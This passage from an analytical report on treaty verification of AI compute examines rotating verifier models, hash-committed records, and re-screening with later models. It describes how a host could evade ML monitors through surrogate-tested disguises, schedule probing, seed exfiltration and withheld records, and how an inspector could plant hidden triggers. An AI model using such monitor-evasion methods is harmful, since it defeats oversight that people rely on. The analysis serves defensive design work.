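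The sealed machine must run only the agreed program and must not reveal the seed or the weights to either state. It also has to be more powerful than a machine that only runs a finished verifier, because training takes more memory and computation. A larger machine gives both states more hardware to examine, and nuclear specialists have struggled to authenticate far simpler equipment.

Secrecy becomes more fragile in one respect. Instead of copying 28 gigabytes of weights, the host needs to steal only the inspector's number, since it already knows its own number and everything else that goes into the training. That number is 256 bits long, nearly a billion times smaller than the file of weights. A faint signal in the machine's power use or timing could carry it out in minutes, at a few bits per second. (The comparison is simple arithmetic.)

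The machine could reduce this risk by adding a third random number from its own hardware and never revealing it, so that stealing the inspector's number would not be enough. But neither state could repeat the training afterwards, and both would have to trust that the third number was random, because an inspector that had tampered with the hardware could use it to choose the seed.

Cankaya's cross-check between the two states' own computers can't replace trust in this machine, because a host computer that repeated the training would need the seed.

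## Rotating verifiers and choosing the model after the evidence is fixed

The inspector can keep the host from rehearsing against the verifier by choosing or training it only after the host has committed to its records by hash. Even a stolen copy of the weights then comes too late to help the host disguise those records. This protects the inspector better than replacing the verifier every few months, because a new verifier usually shares many of its predecessor's weaknesses. The two states can also keep old records and have later models reread them, which makes cheating riskier but also gives an honest host more false alarms to answer.

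### Replacing the verifier regularly

*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that a fixed defence gives attackers the advantage of time. An attacker who has found an input that misleads a model can keep using it as long as the model stays in service. A moving-target defence keeps changing the model to prevent this.

A treaty inspector could bring a new verifier every quarter. This protects almost nothing if the host gets the new weights at the start of the quarter, because the host can repeat its search for disguises on them. Rotation helps only if the host has to prepare its records before it sees the new verifier. The host then has to search for disguises using the old verifier and hope the new one is similar enough for them to work.

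*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that makes ten image classifiers from one base model. It adds random noise to the base model's weights, retrains each copy on pictures shifted or rotated in a different way, and trains some of the copies to resist attacks. After 1,000 queries, it replaces all ten with a new set made the same way.

To test the replacement, the researchers altered images until they misled the first set of models, then tried the successful images on four later sets. About 87 per cent of these images no longer misled the models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only about 21 per cent failed on CIFAR-10.

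A 79 per cent chance of success would deter a treaty host that needs 90.9 per cent, but not one with only three times as much to lose as to gain, which needs 75 per cent. The 79 per cent is also an average over images that nobody had selected for durability. A host could look for disguises that mislead several past verifiers, and those disguises would probably last longer.

Amich and colleagues also measured how often an attack on one model in a set worked on the others. Retraining each copy on differently altered pictures, instead of the same ones, cut the rate from 84 to 78 per cent on CIFAR-10 for one type of attack, and from 52 to 40 per cent on MNIST. More noise in the weights generally made the models less alike, but on MNIST it also made them less accurate. An inspector that fine-tuned the same base model every quarter would also face attacks that work on more than one verifier, because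 its verifiers would be similar.

Rashid and Such (2023) got worse results in an independent study, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, which tested four moving-target defences, including an earlier version of Morphence, as malware detectors. They trained four kinds of surrogate model on each detector's answers and kept only the disguised programs that fooled at least three of the surrogates. Up to 96 per cent of these got past a detector on two collections of Android programs, and up to 42.3 per cent did on a collection of Windows programs.

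The attackers had less freedom with the Windows programs because they could add features but not remove any. A treaty host can't alter its records freely either, so the lower figure may be the better guide, though neither figure comes from data resembling treaty records.

Some of the defences rarely changed the model in use. One replaced its models only when nobody was using the system, and another could choose among several models but in practice always chose the same one. Against three of the four defences, a disguise that had worked once worked again on all of 100 attempts. The fourth, StratDef, switched between different types of model, and successful disguises worked again on 53 to 95 per cent of attempts, depending on the programs. StratDef resisted surrogate attacks well on one of the Android collections, but failed more often when attackers could query it repeatedly.

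Morphence changes its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such estimated that number by sending the same program thousands of times and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows the number can finish an attack before the models change. Rashid and Such advise building the models from different families, changing them on a schedule that users can't influence, and assuming that attackers will learn the settings. A treaty host would probably know the schedule anyway, since it has to let each new model into the building.

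### Records first, verifier second, weights last

Knowing the schedule does the host little good if each verifier arrives after the records it will judge. At the data centre in the running example, one cycle could go like this:

1. From January to March, the taps hash the data centre's traffic, and the host stores the records.
2. On 1 April, the inspector publishes the hash of a verifier that the host has never seen. The inspector may have finished training it the day before.
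3. A lottery that both states control picks 300 of the first quarter's fingerprints.
4. The inspector brings the weights to the sealed room and the host brings the 300 records. The room checks everything against the hashes, and the verifier gives its verdicts.
5. In May, the inspector publishes the weights.
6. In July, the states repeat the process for the second quarter's records with a new verifier.

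A host that wanted to disguise a record in February had to do it without this verifier. If it steals the weights in April or downloads them in May, it can work out how it should have disguised the record, but if it changes the record then, the record will no longer match the hash. The weights still have to enter the host's building, but only after it is too late for the host to use them on that quarter's records. The inspector has to keep them secret only until the end of March, and can do so at home.

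The protection disappears if the same verifier also judges records from April onwards, because a host with a stolen copy could prepare those in advance. Each verifier should therefore judge only records that the taps hashed before its weights entered the host's territory.

The host can still decide whether to hand over a record. With a stolen copy of the verifier, it could privately test the 300 records and then claim that a disk failure had destroyed the two that would fail. The treaty would have to count each missing record as a failed check, or allow very few missing records.

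The inspector gains some freedom too. It can't pick a verifier to suit the sample, because it publishes the verifier's hash before the lottery, but it could train one to flag something its spies had reported from the data centre in February. A jointly drawn seed, or a random draw from a pool fixed in advance, would limit this.

Once the weights are public, the host can rerun the 300 checks, search for hidden triggers and run the model on the rest of the quarter's records, but only after the verdicts have been given. If a trigger caused a false accusation in April, the host may not be able to show it until May, when its rival may already have left the treaty. By then, any secret that the verdicts carried will also have leaked.

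The states could avoid part of the damage by making each "not compliant" verdict provisional until the host has had, say, 60 days to study the published weights. Publishing them then doesn't weaken the inspection, because the records are already fixed. But the delay would give a guilty host two months to prepare a story or hide other evidence.

Late audits could still discourage an inspector from planting triggers again and again. Suppose that each audit has a 22.2 per cent chance of finding a planted behaviour, the average for auditing tools on AuditBench's hardest models. An inspector that planted one in eight successive verifiers would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one discovery. (This is a calculation and assumes independent audits. A trick that defeats the host's tools once might defeat them every time.)

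The host can also use each published verifier as a surrogate for the next one. If successive verifiers are a fair sample of what the inspector's methods produce, the host can test a finished disguise on them, as it could on audited variants, and 32 passes out of 32 would again be enough. Collecting 32 verifiers takes eight years if the inspector publishes one every quarter, but less than three if it publishes one every month, so faster rotation can help the host. The inspector could publish each set of weights a year or two later, though this would delay the audit further, or make each verifier unlike the last.

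### Preparing for last quarter's verifier

Using dissimilar verifiers also causes problems for an honest host. When it decides how to document a dataset or label a file, it too can rely only on its experience with past verifiers, and what satisfied them might not satisfy the next one.

Shao and colleagues study a similar arrangement, in which applicants know every classifier a decision-maker has used except the current one. Write h(x) = 1 if classifier h approves an applicant who looks like x, and h(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Applicants in round t estimate the current classifier by a weighted average of the earlier ones,

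h̃ₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + γhₜ₋₂ + γ²hₜ₋₃ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how long their memory is. They then take on whichever appearance within their reach has the highest average. If γ is close to 0, they consider only the latest classifier. At γ = 0.9, after a long history, the last ten classifiers have about 65 per cent of the weight.

The researchers prove that hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose qualified applicants can present themselves in two ways, A or B. A bank has approved only A for years. It then discovers that some unqualified applicants can also present as A, so it starts approving only B.

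If the bank announced the new rule, qualified applicants would switch to B at once. If they follow the weighted average, they keep choosing A until the new rule has more than half of the weight. At γ = 0.9, that takes seven rounds, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, and the bank wrongly turns away one qualified applicant in each. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds. (These counts are calculated for the simplified example.)

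Under a treaty, A and B might be two ways of documenting where training data came from. A host that documents its data the way the last eight verifiers preferred could get a false alarm from the ninth, and the host would probably make the same mistake in all its records. If the inspector keeps changing what its verifiers look for, the host's estimate will always be out of date.

Shao and colleagues' method for handling such applicants is nearly the opposite of rotation. At γ = 0.9, the decision-maker keeps each classifier until it has made 12 mistakes. By then, applicants give older classifiers less than a third of the weight, so they respond roughly as if they knew the current one. An inspector could perhaps get the benefits of both approaches by changing the model regularly but publishing a stable standard for how the host should prepare its records.

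Guesswork by applicants can also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn from its mistakes. Applicants who know they can't pass change nothing, so the decision-maker sees what they are really like. Applicants who are guessing may change anyway. If k different kinds of applicant can end up looking the same, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about k. This would be less of a problem for a treaty inspector if human arbiters could ask how a flagged record came to look as it does.

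The factor of 10 isn't a forecast that secrecy would cause ten times as many errors. It describes how the worst case grows as memories lengthen, and leaves out constants. The method of waiting for 12 mistakes makes at most 12 times as many as a comparable method makes with a published classifier, if applicants there may also change themselves to no purpose. In the other direction, the proof's own example guarantees only two mistakes at γ = 0.9, compared with one if the decision-maker reveals its classifier. (The 12 and the two come from putting γ = 0.9 into the published formulas.)

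The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the set would make no mistakes, that the applicants arrive in the most damaging order, and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise. The decision-maker learns after each round whether it judged correctly, whereas a treaty inspector rarely finds out about a violation it missed. The theorem doesn't cover an inspector that draws its verifiers at random, and the researchers leave that case open.

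A cheating host wouldn't behave like these applicants, who choose whatever looks best on average, even if the chance of approval is poor. A host that needs a 90.9 per cent chance of approval would stay honest if past verifiers disagreed about its disguise. The result is therefore mainly a reason to expect false alarms for honest hosts, and is little help in estimating how many violations would get through.

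### Reading old records with new models

The 2026 draft architecture for low-trust compute verification goes further by having its auditing room run new software on old records. Someone may find a way to evade any one method of analysis, but if the records can be inspected again three years later, a cheating host has to guess what software not yet written will fail to detect.

Suppose a violating record passes its first check, and four later models then read it, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing it. If the models err independently, the record survives all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If they tend to miss the same things, its chances are better. (All the figures in the table are calculated, and each case keeps the 80 per cent chance per model.)

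| How the later models err | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|
| Independently | 41% |
| 60% of disguises fool every model, and the rest fool each model half the time | 62.5% |
| Always on the same records | 80% |

The difference matters most for a host that has little to lose. A host that stands to lose only as much as it could gain needs a 50 per cent chance of escaping. Four independent models would deter it, but not four with the overlaps in the lower rows. Later models may well be better at the task, which would lower the 80 per cent, but language models from different companies already share many errors.

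Re-screening also deters a host only if it would still care about being caught years later. A state that wants a forbidden model for a war next year will get the benefit before the second reading, and the leaders who ordered the violation may have left office by the fourth reading.

Rereading the same records with new models also adds false alarms. If a verifier checks 3,600 records a year and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, the first reading produces 3.6 false alarms on average. If four later models read the same records and err independently at the same rate, the total rises to 18. Under a rule that calls in people after the third accusation, an honest host could expect them to return repeatedly over the same year's work.

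Every reading also gives the inspector another verdict. Without a cap on accusations, five readings raise the maximum leak from 3,600 bits to 18,000. An inspector with no limit on models could also keep running new ones until one returned an accusation. The states would therefore have to agree in advance how many later models may read a record, when they may read it, and who chooses them.

The host has to keep its secrets in readable form for years. It must preserve the files exactly so that they still match their hashes. The archive would be an obvious target for spies and disloyal staff. Keeping only the records that the lottery had picked would make the archive much smaller, but later models could then find only violations that were in the original sample.

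A time limit would let the host eventually delete the files. With one new model a year and a limit of five years, a cheating host would know that five more models would check each record. A longer limit deters cheating more, but it makes the archive larger and old records harder to explain, since the people who created them may have left. Later models should apply the treaty as it stood when the host made the record. Otherwise, a stricter interpretation could turn lawful work into a violation after the fact.

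The states would also need an appeal procedure. A flag from a later model could open a review instead of counting as an accusation. The procedure would have to settle who may read the record, how much else the host must reveal, how long the review can last and what happens if the reviewers can't decide. The host will point out that the original verifier passed the record, which can't be a complete defence because the second reading is meant to catch what the first one missed.

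### Certifying every new model

Both rotation and re-screening require a supply of new models that the two states accept. Amich and colleagues, in their design for renewing sets of classifiers, require the stock of prepared sets to last longer than it takes to make another. In a treaty, approval would probably take longer than training. If testing a verifier takes nine months and the inspector needs a new one each quarter, the two states will have three in testing at any time.

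Long preparation also undermines the plan to fix the evidence before choosing the model. A verifier that is tested for nine months exists well before the host creates the records it will evaluate. The host then has nine months to steal the verifier, and a good opportunity to do so if the joint tests take place in the host's building.

The states could shorten the process by certifying the sealed room, its computers and the program that runs the model once, since only the weights need to change. They could also approve a training procedure in advance and run it with a jointly generated random seed after each quarter's records are fixed. They would still have to test each finished model's error rates.

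The host's audits after publication would also cause disputes. Suppose an auditing tool wrongly reports a hidden trigger in 2 per cent of clean models. Over ten years of quarterly verifiers, the host would audit 40 of them and have a 55 per cent chance of at least one false discovery. With a new verifier each year, it would audit ten, and the chance would fall to 18 per cent. (The 2 per cent is an assumption, since the published tests are too small to establish a rate.)

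As long as each verifier judges only records that the taps hashed before it arrived, the host can't rehearse against it, whether verifiers change every three months or every year. A yearly change also gives the host fewer published verifiers to practise on. The main drawback is that a violation in January would go unexamined until the following year.
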